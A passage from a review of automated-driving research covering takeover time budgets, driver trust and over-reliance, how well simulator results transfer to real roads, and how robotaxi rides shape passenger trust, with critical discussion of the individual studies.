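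| Understand | Works out what is wrong and which lane is free | Which vehicles she remembers afterwards |
| Get ready | Takes the wheel and finds the pedals | First touch of the wheel |
| Act | Brakes or steers | First deliberate braking or steering |
| Stabilise | Settles into a lane and a safe speed | Peak acceleration, closest approach to other vehicles, collisions |

People don't always follow this order. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) gave 30 Volvo employees four takeover requests each on public roads, in a car that a hidden person drove from the back seat. After 72 per cent of the requests, drivers first looked at the instrument panel, where the request appeared. Everyone switched off the automation within 10 seconds, but about 5 per cent did so without having looked ahead. Drivers took up to 15 seconds to start watching the road as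 much as they did when driving manually.

Speed and quality therefore need separate measures. A driver who switches off the automation after two seconds without looking up has a fast takeover time but doesn't know what is in front of her. Someone who spends two more seconds checking the mirrors is slower but probably safer, provided the car has left enough time.

### What a second is worth

The time budget is the number of seconds between the takeover request and the moment at which the driver must have acted. At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres per second, so it covers about 253 metres in a 7-second budget. If the driver needs three seconds before she brakes, 108 metres are gone and about 144 remain. The steady braking she then needs to stop in time is:

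a = v / (2 × (T − R))

- a is the deceleration, in metres per second squared.
- v is the car's speed, in metres per second.
- T is the time budget, in seconds.
- R is the driver's response time, in seconds.

The factor of 2 is there because a car that brakes evenly to a stop averages half its starting speed, so it takes twice as long to cover the remaining distance. In this example a is 36.1 ÷ 8, or 4.5 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. If the driver takes four seconds to respond, a rises to 6.0. At five seconds it reaches 9.0, which is about as hard as a good car can brake on a dry road. Each extra second of delay increases the required braking by more than the last. Cutting the budget from seven seconds to five has the same effect as responding two seconds later.

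### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared these two time budgets in a BMW simulator. The analysis covered 28 BMW employees, who did a visual search task on a screen while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 15 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an accident in their lane, just as their own car issued a takeover request. Another 13 employees came upon the same accident while driving manually.

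| Average | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, braking and cornering combined | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with more time used much of it before they acted. By the formula above, braking at the average moment would still require less deceleration with the long time budget (4.3 m/s²) than with the short one (5.7 m/s²). Drivers with five seconds also made stranger choices. Two swerved onto the hard shoulder, and at least one stopped completely without needing to. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the next lane empty, so failing to look had no consequences.

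The comparison with manual drivers is limited, partly because it included only five manual drivers in the 5-second condition and eight in the other. Pipkorn also notes that when the request and the hazard arrive together, people coming out of automated driving must first get their hands back on the wheel and their eyes back on the road, while manual drivers can act at once. An earlier request could remove the part of the gap caused by this preparation time.

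Drivers do need some minimum time to take over, though. In another simulator experiment, drivers were watching a video when the automation switched off. Few of those who had two seconds to respond got past the hazard safely, while most of those with five or eight seconds did.

### When there is no hurry

A car that leaves the motorway at a planned exit can prompt the driver to take over well in advance. Eriksson and Stanton thought researchers had neglected such routine handovers, and measured them in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). Drivers took longer to resume control when they had a secondary task. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the times also varied enormously, and that the researchers advised designers to consider the whole range, not just the average. Across the literature, Pipkorn reports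 takeover times from 0.7 to 23.8 seconds.

The range of takeover times matters as well as the average. Suppose that drivers take 5 seconds on average but one in twenty needs more than 12. A system that allows 7 seconds would give the average driver enough time, but too little for at least one in twenty. Some of the slow drivers are probably not struggling. A driver who knows that the exit is a kilometre away may finish what she is saying before she takes over, so a long takeover time in a calm situation is weak evidence of how quickly she could take over in an emergency.

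### What makes takeovers faster, and what makes them better

The broadest evidence on speed comes from a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. As Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, summarise it, drivers took over sooner in four circumstances:

- the situation was urgent
- they were not holding a device
- their secondary task did not occupy their eyes
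- they had already experienced a takeover

Age explained only a small part of the variation.

Factors that speed up a takeover do not necessarily make it safer. Gold's drivers were faster but clumsier when they had less time. A separate meta-analysis that also covered quality found that drivers did better when they had ample time, no traffic around them and some training. Schnebelen and colleagues cite another experiment in which a harder secondary task did not delay drivers' hands reaching the wheel, but apparently delayed them in working out what to do and made the takeover significantly worse.

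Most laboratory tasks are also less engaging than a phone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, had 32 people in a simulator either stick to one task or switch freely between several. In the 20 seconds before a takeover request, people with a free choice typically didn't look at the traffic at all. Their median trust in the car was higher (78 against 71 out of 100), and they felt less ready to take over (52 against 62). They seem to have known that they were less prepared, which is a large part of good calibration, but they carried on with the tasks. The link between how absorbed people were in the tasks and collisions differed between the two conditions, but the link with reaction time did not differ significantly. The analysis treated many takeovers by the same 32 people as independent, which makes modest differences look more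 certain than they are.

Drivers can look away from the road even without a phone. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026), 34 people had no secondary task but still spent long periods during automated driving looking at a tablet that displayed the car's status.

Schnebelen's own experiment tested whether some people are better at taking over. Its 113 drivers, aged 20 to 60, read a scrolling text while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h. The car in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary vehicle, and a takeover request gave the drivers eight seconds to act. Two faster cars were approaching in the only other lane, and within three seconds the first had disappeared into the blind spot. Drivers could move between the two cars, slow down and follow both, or stop. The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver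 hit nothing.

Spatial working memory, measured separately with a standard task, was the best predictor of success. Annual mileage and skill at tracking a moving target by hand also helped. People who were good at suppressing distractions did worse, perhaps because they had concentrated so well on the text. The model classified about 71 per cent of drivers correctly, a modest improvement on always predicting a collision, which would have been right for 59 per cent of drivers in an earlier study with a similar scenario.

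In this scenario, a driver who responded after three seconds could still have stopped by braking at only 3.1 m/s². Collisions in such a situation come mostly from bad decisions, which a measure of how quickly drivers touch the wheel would not detect.

### Crashing with both eyes on the road

The drivers discussed so far all got a signal. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied drivers who got none, using a real car on a Swedish test track. Their 106 participants worked for Volvo, but not on automation. For half an hour, each supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h.

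The test car then approached an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could briefly see it from a crest more than ten seconds away, but the vehicle in front then hid it again. That vehicle swerved out of the way about three seconds before the test car would reach the obstacle.

| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short instruction to supervise, no reminders | 6 steered; the car braked for everyone |
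| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 3, hands optional | 30 | Class on the car's limits, reminders to watch the road | 7 hit the obstacle |
| 3, hands required | 30 | The same, plus reminders to hold the wheel | 9 hit the obstacle |

In the first experiment, which served as a baseline, the instructions called the vehicle a self-driving car but asked people to supervise it. More than a third looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked automatically, so nobody can say how many would have crashed.

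In the later experiments, where the car did not brake, reminders largely kept drivers watching the road. But all five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. The third experiment added a half-hour class with videos, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. Sixteen of the 60 drivers still hit the obstacle. Nine of these were in the group that had to hold the wheel, and seven of the nine were holding it just before the crash.

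In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed. Most of those who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they had to do something. Others said that the car had seemed to be in control, or that it had driven without error until then. One driver from the second experiment had been about to steer, but thought the car would do it.

An earlier failure did not reliably make drivers more alert. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and six of the 16 drivers did not intervene.

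The drivers who crashed had noticed and looked, and some already had their hands in place, but they misjudged whether they or the car would act. The test track probably made this worse, because two researchers sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some participants reasoned that hitting the object would not be dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had deliberately left it to the car. The 28 per cent is therefore not an estimate for real roads, but it is easy to imagine drivers making the same mistake there.

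A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), had a similar result. Drivers responded later to hazards and came closer to a collision with hands-off Level 2 automation than when driving manually. In manual driving, most of them acted before the hazard became urgent.

### How much of this is trust?

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos of the same 76 drivers. After the drive, each driver had rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the car to handle the obstacle. All 21 crashes were among the 46 drivers with high trust, and none were among the 26 with low trust. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers then steered later, typically 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers.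 Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not significantly change when they steered.

However, drivers rated their trust after they knew how the event had ended. Someone who has just hit a bag while waiting for the car to brake has an obvious reason to say she trusted it, and someone who grabbed the wheel may conclude that he didn't trust it much. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes. High trust was also not enough to produce a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

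Other evidence suggests that general trust is a poor predictor of how drivers respond to takeover requests. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023), an on-board assistant gave accurate information either always or 67 per cent of the time. When drivers had to ask for the information, they complied with fewer takeover requests from the less accurate assistant, but their reported trust did not change.

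The experiments on uncertainty displays also weaken the case for a simple link between high trust and bad takeovers, because takeovers improved whether average trust fell or rose. Takeovers can affect trust, too. In the simulator experiment with the video, people who had only two seconds to take over rated the car as less trustworthy than those who had five or eight.

Other evidence links higher trust to worse takeovers. *Do you trust me?* (2023) cites earlier studies in which drivers with more trust took over more slowly or not at all. In "Introduction matters", people who had received the trust-promoting introduction had more collisions, although they had also had less practice. The experiment in *Do you trust me?* is weaker evidence than it seems. Most participants did not intervene when their car swerved around a sudden hazard, and the researchers took this as a sign of trust without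 asking participants about their trust. The experiment therefore can't show that trust was the reason they did not intervene.

These results are easier to reconcile if general trust in a car is different from expecting it to handle a specific situation. A driver can rate a car 6 out of 7 because it keeps its lane very well and still know that it won't stop for a rubbish bag. Drivers' behaviour on the test track seems to have depended on whether they believed the car would deal with the object in front of them at that moment. That belief is close to what Lee and See call specificity, and a single trust score measures it only crudely. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would ask drivers just before the obstacle appears what they expect the car to do.

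### What Level 3 rules promise

Pipkorn also describes a later study that used the same track event, with a system that drove the car by itself and then requested a takeover. The request came either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, both before the vehicle in front swerved. Nobody crashed, and drivers who got the earlier request generally started braking before they could fully see what was wrong.

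The alert may not be the only reason drivers avoided crashing. A third group, who steered while adaptive cruise control managed their speed, received no takeover request and did not crash either. People who were steering, or who had just switched the automation off, had no reason to wait for the car to swerve. The drop from 28 per cent to zero is large, but it is not a clean comparison because the figures come from separate studies with different participants.

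International rules are meant to guarantee that warning. SAE International's definition of Level 3 calls for enough time to take over but does not specify how many seconds. A United Nations regulation for low-speed systems is more specific. According to Pipkorn's summary of the 2021 text, the car must request a takeover for events known when the driver switches the system on, such as a motorway exit, and for likely events it meets on the way, such as roadworks. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the request.

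In ten seconds, a car travels 361 metres at 130 km/h and 178 metres at 64 km/h. No sensor can give ten seconds' warning of an obstacle that another vehicle hides until the last moment, so the car has to avoid that kind of obstacle by itself. The 5-second emergency in Gold's simulator therefore tests human limits more than it shows how an approved system should behave.

Drivers who take over within the 10 seconds may still not be ready. In Pipkorn's research on public roads, all the drivers took over within that time, but their attention took up to 15 seconds to recover. She suggests that a driver monitoring system could stop people from switching off the automation before they have looked at the road.

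Taking over in time is much easier at low speed. At 64 km/h, the limit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in motorway jams, a driver with a 7-second budget who responds after three seconds needs to brake at only 2.2 m/s² to stop in time, half as hard as at 130 km/h. Even so, Mercedes has replaced Drive Pilot with a Level 2 system, which may give no warning if it misses an obstacle, so the driver has to know that she is responsible for braking.

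## Whether simulator findings hold on real roads

Most of what researchers know about takeovers, uncertainty displays and changes in trust during a drive comes from simulators, mainly because it would be too dangerous to send a volunteer towards a stopped lorry on a real motorway at 120 km/h. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a simulator study, notes that simulators also let researchers control and repeat a critical event. If the lorry appears at the same second for every driver, a difference between two groups probably comes from whatever the researchers changed.

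Simulator studies lack several features of real driving that could affect trust. A simulated crash hurts nobody. A fixed-base simulator doesn't move, and even a moving platform reproduces only part of a car's motion. Sessions usually end within an hour or two, so participants can't get bored with the system over months of use. They also have no reason of their own to make the trip, such as getting to work on time, and they read a tablet during the drive because a researcher gave it to them.

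### Same numbers or same order

*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) describes two standards researchers use to judge a simulator. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if people produce the same numbers in it as on the road. It has relative validity if the numbers differ but an effect goes in the same direction and conditions rank in the same order.

Suppose drivers in a simulator take over in 3 seconds with empty hands and 4.5 seconds when holding a tablet. If they also take 3 and 4.5 seconds on the road, the simulator has absolute validity for takeover time. If they take 2 and 3 seconds on the road, it has only relative validity. An engineer could still use the simulator to learn that tablets slow people down, but not to decide how many seconds of warning a car should give.

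It makes little sense to call a simulator valid without naming the measure, because it can closely match on-road values on one measure and not on another. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* compared manual driving in the two settings after a placebo or a dose of dronabinol, a synthetic form of the active ingredient in cannabis. After the placebo, the standard deviation of drivers' lane position was 20.3 cm in the simulator and 19.6 cm on the road, and it increased with the dose in both settings. But drivers took 2.29 seconds to respond to speed changes by the car ahead in the simulator and 2.75 seconds on the road.

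### The same takeover request on a screen and on the M40

In 2017, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared takeovers on real roads with takeovers in a simulator. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a tablet beside the instruments prompted them to take control or hand it back, using the same voice messages as an earlier simulator experiment. Drivers could wait to respond until they felt it was safe.

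| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Median time to hand control to the car | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Slowest takeover | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

Drivers responded about 30 per cent faster on the road than in the simulator, so the simulator did not have absolute validity. Eriksson, de Winter and Stanton (2018), in *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator*, describe the result as an indication of relative validity because response times were distributed similarly in both settings, with most people responding within a few seconds and a few taking much longer.

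The evidence for relative validity is a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of takeover times, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers first sorted each set from fastest to slowest. Sorting makes almost any two sets of times correlate strongly, even if the people who are slow in one setting are fast in the other. The only order the medians show also differed between the two settings. In the simulator, people took longer to take control than to give it up, while on the road they were slightly quicker to take it. The difference on the road was only a tenth of a second, though, and may be noise.

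The settings also differed in ways unrelated to realism. In the simulator, drivers had to press a button on a touch screen, while in the Tesla they could brake, steer or push a stalk. The road drivers had also completed extra training, which the insurance required. Eriksson thinks these differences matter less than the road itself, because earlier comparisons of other in-car tasks also found faster responses on the road. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the causes. It involved no emergencies, so it doesn't show whether drivers respond to them in a simulator as they would on the road.

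### The same people in a simulated and a real car

Two experiments at the University of the West of England measured trust in both a simulator and a real vehicle. In the first, reported in *Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers* (Morgan, Williams and colleagues, 2018), 46 people rode in an automated Land Rover on campus roads and in a simulator that used the same decision-making software. They rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each turn at a T-junction.

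Average trust was almost identical, at 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 in the car, though on left turns people trusted the simulator significantly more. In both settings, people trusted the vehicle more on a right turn into a side road when another vehicle was coming, perhaps because they saw it give way to the other vehicle. The researchers had expected other traffic to lower trust.

The follow-up, *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles* (Parkin, Crawford and colleagues, 2022), added pedestrians and cyclists. Seventy-six participants completed enough circuits in both settings for a comparison.

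| What the vehicle did | Trust on the road | Trust in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Overtook a parked car, nobody coming | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Waited for an oncoming cyclist, then overtook | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Drove over an empty zebra crossing | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Stopped at the crossing for a pedestrian | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Turned into an empty side road | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Waited for a pedestrian, then turned | 8.0 | 8.0 |
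| Waited for an oncoming cyclist, then turned | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Averaged over all seven situations, trust was similar on the road (8.1) and in the simulator (7.9). But watching the vehicle wait for a cyclist before overtaking raised trust by half a point on the road and not at all in the simulator, so a simulator study alone would have missed this effect.

At the crossing, the pedestrian's presence lowered trust on the road and raised it in the simulator. Parkin and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the simulation, which began with a noisy burst of acceleration just before the empty crossing. Viewpoint also differed, because cyclist and pedestrian participants watched the real vehicle from the pavement but sat inside the simulated one, while drivers sat inside both. The change of setting did not affect the two groups' ratings differently, so viewpoint is probably not the main explanation.

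Both experiments seem to contradict the idea that real danger lowers trust, but the real vehicle was not very dangerous. In the first experiment, it never exceeded 20 mph, a safety driver could take over, and marshals stood around the circuit.

### Trust on an ordinary Dutch motorway

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), thirty people drove a production Toyota Corolla on public roads around Delft and Rotterdam, partly manually and partly with its Level 2 system on. Every 40 seconds, a researcher in the back seat asked how much they trusted the automation and how much they trusted the situation as a whole.

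Drivers trusted the situation only slightly more on a quiet motorway than on a busy one (84.9 against 82.1 per cent of the scale), and their trust in the automation did not differ significantly between roads. They disagreed with the car's steering about three times a minute, but those who disagreed more often did not report significantly less trust afterwards. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021), an online survey of owners, also found high trust, averaging 4.41 out of 5 for keeping speed and distance.

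In the same group's simulator study, *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, He, Stapel and colleagues asked 25 people to supervise a Level 2 car while other vehicles merged and braked in front of it. Perceived risk and trust changed together from event to event, and in the most critical events people's pupils widened more when they felt more at risk.

On the road, Stapel's team found no visible change in pupil size or heart rate at moments that drivers reported as risky. Skin conductance responded most clearly, but in fewer than half of the events. A neural network trained on all three signals to tell risky events from uneventful driving recognised 59 per cent of the risky events and wrongly flagged 36 per cent of the uneventful moments. A car that estimated trust from such signals would often be wrong, even if the method had worked well in a laboratory.

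Some of this contrast comes from how risk was measured. Drivers reported it by squeezing a sensor on the thumb, and half of them sometimes forgot to do so. The Dutch traffic also produced few events as alarming as the scripted ones.

### What happens when something is at stake

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, added risk to a simulator. Their 40 participants, aged 19 to 52, had little or no experience of automated driving. Each took three 15-minute motorway drives in a simulated Level 3 car and could watch YouTube on a tablet, though they remained responsible for safety. They rated their trust eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

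On the first drive the sun shone and the car drove reliably. On the second, there was heavy rain, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half of their promised payment depended on how well they drove. (Everyone received the full amount in the end.)

| Average | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
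| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Reported trust and both kinds of reliance all changed in the sensible direction, and Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. Their experiment can't show which part of the risk mattered, because it always combined the rain, the swerves and the money. The swerves were also evidence that the car drove worse, which should lower trust even when nothing is at stake. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception (2025)* suggests that a sense of risk can have some effect by itself, since people given information describing a high risk trusted an automated vehicle less than a control group did.

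All participants also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger's team argues that this order worked against their result, because trust normally grows with use. That argument is reasonable for trust, but participants may have looked at the video less on the second drive because they were tired of it.

On the third drive the car failed twice, each time swerving into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Half the participants experienced the failures near the start of the drive and half near the end. Trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, which is not a significant difference. In the early group, trust was rising ten seconds after the second failure and recovered fully before the end of the drive. Drivers watched the road more when the car failed, then went back to the video just as quickly.

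Ebinger's team worries that drivers lose the benefits of automation while their trust recovers, but the speed of the recovery seems more worrying. Drivers trusted the car as much as before after at most 11 minutes of good driving, even though it had left its lane twice within about five kilometres.

A simulator study with nothing at stake probably overstates how much people would trust a car, and how long they would look away from the road, when conditions feel dangerous. It may also misjudge the value of a display, because a warning that makes relaxed drivers look up helps less if heavy rain has already made them do so.

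Ordinary driving doesn't feel dangerous. Converted to the percentage scale used in the Corolla study, trust was 79 per cent on Ebinger's sunny drive and 46 per cent on the rainy one. The Corolla drivers' trust in the automation averaged 75 per cent. The studies involved different systems and different people, but the comparison suggests that a simulator, which poses no real danger, may represent an uneventful commute fairly well but a frightening one badly.

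### One failure in half an hour

Even in a highly realistic simulator, participants usually see failures far more often than they would on real roads. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a real car makes a dangerous mistake once every 5,000 miles on average. If researchers script one mistake into a half-hour, 30-mile simulator drive, the simulated car fails about 167 times as often per mile.

The simulator participant learns within half an hour that the car can fail and that watching the road is useful. A commuter who drives the same 30 miles every working day has an 88 per cent chance of seeing no failure in her first month, and so of learning the opposite. *Trust in automated vehicles* treats malfunctions, and recovery from them, as a fundamental part of the experience that calibrates trust, and a commuter who sees no failure lacks that part.

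Researchers can't simply reproduce the real failure rate in a simulator. If 40 participants drove 30 miles each, there would be a 79 per cent chance that nobody saw a failure. Researchers therefore have to make failures occur after fewer miles, which lets them study how people react to a failure but not how thousands of miles without one shape trust beforehand.

The kind of failure a study uses also matters. Ekman, Johansson and Karlsson (2021) note that people are likely to lose trust when automation fails at an easy task. Staying in lane on a motorway looks easy, so the swerves in Ebinger's study may have reduced drivers' trust more than a mistake at a confusing junction would have.

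Simulator participants probably become more watchful than owners because they see frequent failures, but probably also less watchful because they are in no danger. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Who takes part and who drops out

People who volunteer for an experiment on automated driving suspect that something will happen. Morgan and colleagues point out that participants probably learn to expect takeover requests and prepare for them, even when the requests come at unpredictable times. Road experiments can have the same problem. In Eriksson's, for example, drivers received a request at least every 45 seconds.

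Many simulator participants are also young and have had little time to develop the driving habits that automation might change. The men in the experiment by Tang and colleagues had held a licence for 1.5 years on average. In the study by Walker and colleagues that compared drivers' trust with engineers' opinions, participants were 21 on average and usually drove once or twice a week. Jeevanandam and Jain tested people aged 19 to 33.

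Road studies often overstate how well ordinary drivers, such as commuters, would respond, because insurers and safety rules favour the use of skilled drivers. In 2015 Google reported that its professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to failures of its prototypes, over 272 events on public roads.

Simulators also make some people sick. In Morgan's experiment, 11 per cent of participants had dropped out of the simulator after one circuit and 24 per cent after three. Parkin's team therefore limited its simulator sessions to two circuits. The results apply to people who can tolerate a simulator, and mild nausea may have affected the trust ratings of some who stayed.

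### Test tracks, hidden drivers and recordings

Researchers have three main ways to get closer to real driving.

| Method | What it adds | What researchers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Test track | A real car and real motion | Normal traffic, and much of the danger |
| Hidden driver | Real traffic, in a car that seems to drive itself | Staged emergencies on public roads |
| Naturalistic recording | People's own trips and habits, over weeks or months | Control over what happens, and usually trust ratings at the moment it happens |

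On a test track, researchers can stage a failure in a moving car, as Victor and colleagues did with the rubbish bag. But participants know the researchers arranged the obstacle, so it may not seem dangerous.

In a hidden-driver, or Wizard of Oz, study, a person drives the car, but the participant can't see them or doesn't know they are driving. This lets researchers test a Level 3 car before anyone has built one, and Pipkorn used the method to study takeovers on public roads. Walker and colleagues describe a 2019 study, also using this method, in which passengers found a defensive driving style more trustworthy than an aggressive one. The method works well for studying driving style and routine takeovers, but less well for studying calibration, because the car has the abilities of a skilled human driver and makes human mistakes.

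Of these methods, only naturalistic recordings, such as those of the borrowed Volvos, capture boredom and drivers' own reasons for travelling. However, they rarely include serious failures.

### Which findings carry over

The best-supported finding is that trust grows when nothing goes wrong. Kraus and colleagues saw this in a simulator, and Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues found that drivers' trust in the system for ordinary motorway driving rose after 20 minutes on Dutch roads. Takeover times also vary widely both in simulators and on real roads, with a few drivers taking much longer than the rest. Researchers have found in a simulator and on a test track that people respond late when they are supervising a car that seems to be working well.

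Exact figures from simulators transfer poorly to real roads. A carmaker should not take a time budget in seconds directly from a simulator, or assume that a trust score of 5.7 would be the same on the road. Small differences between traffic situations are also unreliable, as in the example of the cyclist beside the parked car. Physiological measures of trust have transferred worst, because the signals are weak and ambiguous in everyday traffic.

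Researchers have not properly tested several important findings on real roads, including the effect of uncertainty displays, the models that predict trust from one event to the next, and the rapid recovery of trust after a dangerous failure. They can't make a volunteer's car swerve into the next lane of a real motorway. They could instead ask owners to rate their trust every week, then compare the ratings from before and after a serious mistake recorded in the car's logs.

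## How riding in a robotaxi changes trust

A robotaxi passenger cannot take over the driving, even if she sees a hazard, so her trust shows mainly in whether she rides, in what weather, and whom she brings. Over-trust might lead her to leave her seat belt off or fail to call for help when the car behaves strangely. Under-trust might lead her to drive home tired instead of ordering a ride, or to climb out of a stopped car into moving traffic.

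Some services kept an employee on board as a safety operator for years, but most have now stopped. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Waymo ran cars with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and WeRide and Uber did the same in Abu Dhabi. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had completed 17 million rides by November 2025, and Pony.ai received a permit in 2025 for driverless service across Shenzhen. Amazon's Zoox built a vehicle with no steering wheel.

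Tesla has been slower to remove its safety monitors. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the cars in Austin appeared to be running without monitors. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the company announced a million unsupervised miles on 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July. That total does not show whether every Tesla robotaxi now runs without a monitor. Remote staff also back up some driverless cars, and in at least one Chinese service they can take over the driving.

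### Why riders trust the cars more than other people do

People who have ridden in a robotaxi are far more confident in driverless cars than people who haven't. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), a market-research survey, puts confidence at 76 per cent among riders and 20 per cent among the general population without that experience. Among people who had only seen robotaxis in their own city, it was 34 per cent. The survey covered 773 people in five American cities with robotaxis and 3,000 people nationally. JD Power takes the gap as a sign that experience builds trust.

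Selection could produce the same gap if people who already trust driverless cars are more likely to ride in them. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 trust the cars, and riding in one never changes anybody's mind. If 38 of those 200 try a robotaxi, and only 12 of the other 800 do, then 76 per cent of riders will trust the cars, compared with 17 per cent of everyone else.

Robotaxi riders are still a small group. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, or about 64 people, had recently used a driverless ride service. It is unclear why non-riders are more confident in driverless cars in cities with robotaxis. They may have grown used to the cars, or companies may have launched in cities where people already liked new technology.

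An earlier edition of the survey, JD Power (2023), covered 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, including non-riders, and asked the riders how their trust had changed during a ride. CBT News reports that 51 per cent of the riders had kept a high level of trust, 47 per cent had gained trust and 2 per cent had lost it. This method avoids comparing riders with non-riders, but it relies on memory, and someone who enjoyed the ride may remember being more nervous beforehand than she was. The result also suggests that people who already trusted the technology were more likely to ride. About half of the riders apparently trusted it before they got in, while only 20 per cent of Americans were comfortable with companies testing it on nearby roads.

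But people also ride for reasons other than trust. Deng and He interviewed 18 people in China who had taken from one to more than 100 rides, and many had first tried a robotaxi because it was cheap, a friend suggested it, or they were curious. One had paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that would have cost about 30 by taxi. Someone who rides to save money may start out no more trusting than non-riders, so riding itself could still explain part of the gap in trust between the two groups.

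The interviews have a different selection problem. Participants had to have ridden in a robotaxi within the previous six months, which excludes anyone who stopped riding after a bad ride a year earlier. All the participants were also under 30.

Online reviews over-represent satisfied customers even more. Riders gave very high ratings to most of more than 10,500 early Waymo trips, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo's test riders offer honest opinions on its robo-taxi service*. But each trip is rated separately, so an enthusiast who rides 50 times can leave 50 good ratings, while a frightened passenger who never returns leaves at most one bad one.

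Studies of social media face a similar difficulty, because people choose whether to post. *Who Moves with the Robotaxi* sorted online comments by the writer's role and found that passengers expressed trust and described good rides. The obstacles to riding routinely were mostly practical, such as service boundaries and the walk to a pick-up point. *Recent Surge in Public Interest in Transportation* (2024) examined Chinese posts about Apollo Go from July 2024. It found that personal rides were among the main subjects of positive comments, while negative comments, many of which may have come from people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, focused on lost jobs, safety and breakdowns.

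### Asking the same people before and after

A better design measures trust before people ride and again afterwards. The most detailed example is the Federal Transit Administration's *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice* (2021), a study that Waymo helped run in the Phoenix area. The participants were older people and people with disabilities, who could order a Waymo through a subsidised travel programme between September 2019 and March 2020. Every ride had a safety operator on board. Fifty-one people completed a survey beforehand, 35 completed one in the spring and 39 did so after the service ended.

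Among those who used Waymo, the share who agreed that self-driving cars are safer than human-driven ones rose from 46.7 per cent (14 of 30) to 64.3 per cent (18 of 28). The Federal Transit Administration found the overall shift in answers statistically significant, and agreement also became stronger. Some of the shift came from people who had offered no opinion at first. Only eight respondents never used Waymo, too few to serve as a comparison group.

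Willingness to ride alone in a fully self-driving car did not change. The Federal Transit Administration finds this unsurprising, since nobody had experienced a ride without the operator. It may also be a sign of good calibration, because a smooth ride with a trained employee at the wheel is little evidence of how the car would manage without one. However, most riders were already willing, which left limited room for an increase, and the wording of the question changed between surveys.

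Other before-and-after studies also found rising trust, though not in commercial robotaxis. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a field experiment at a pedestrian crossing, 18 people became more confident as passengers of an automated vehicle and one became less confident. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), 31 people reported more trust after their first drive in a production automated car, and the average rose from 4.84 to 6.12. As drivers, they could intervene, so part of their trust may have been confidence in themselves.

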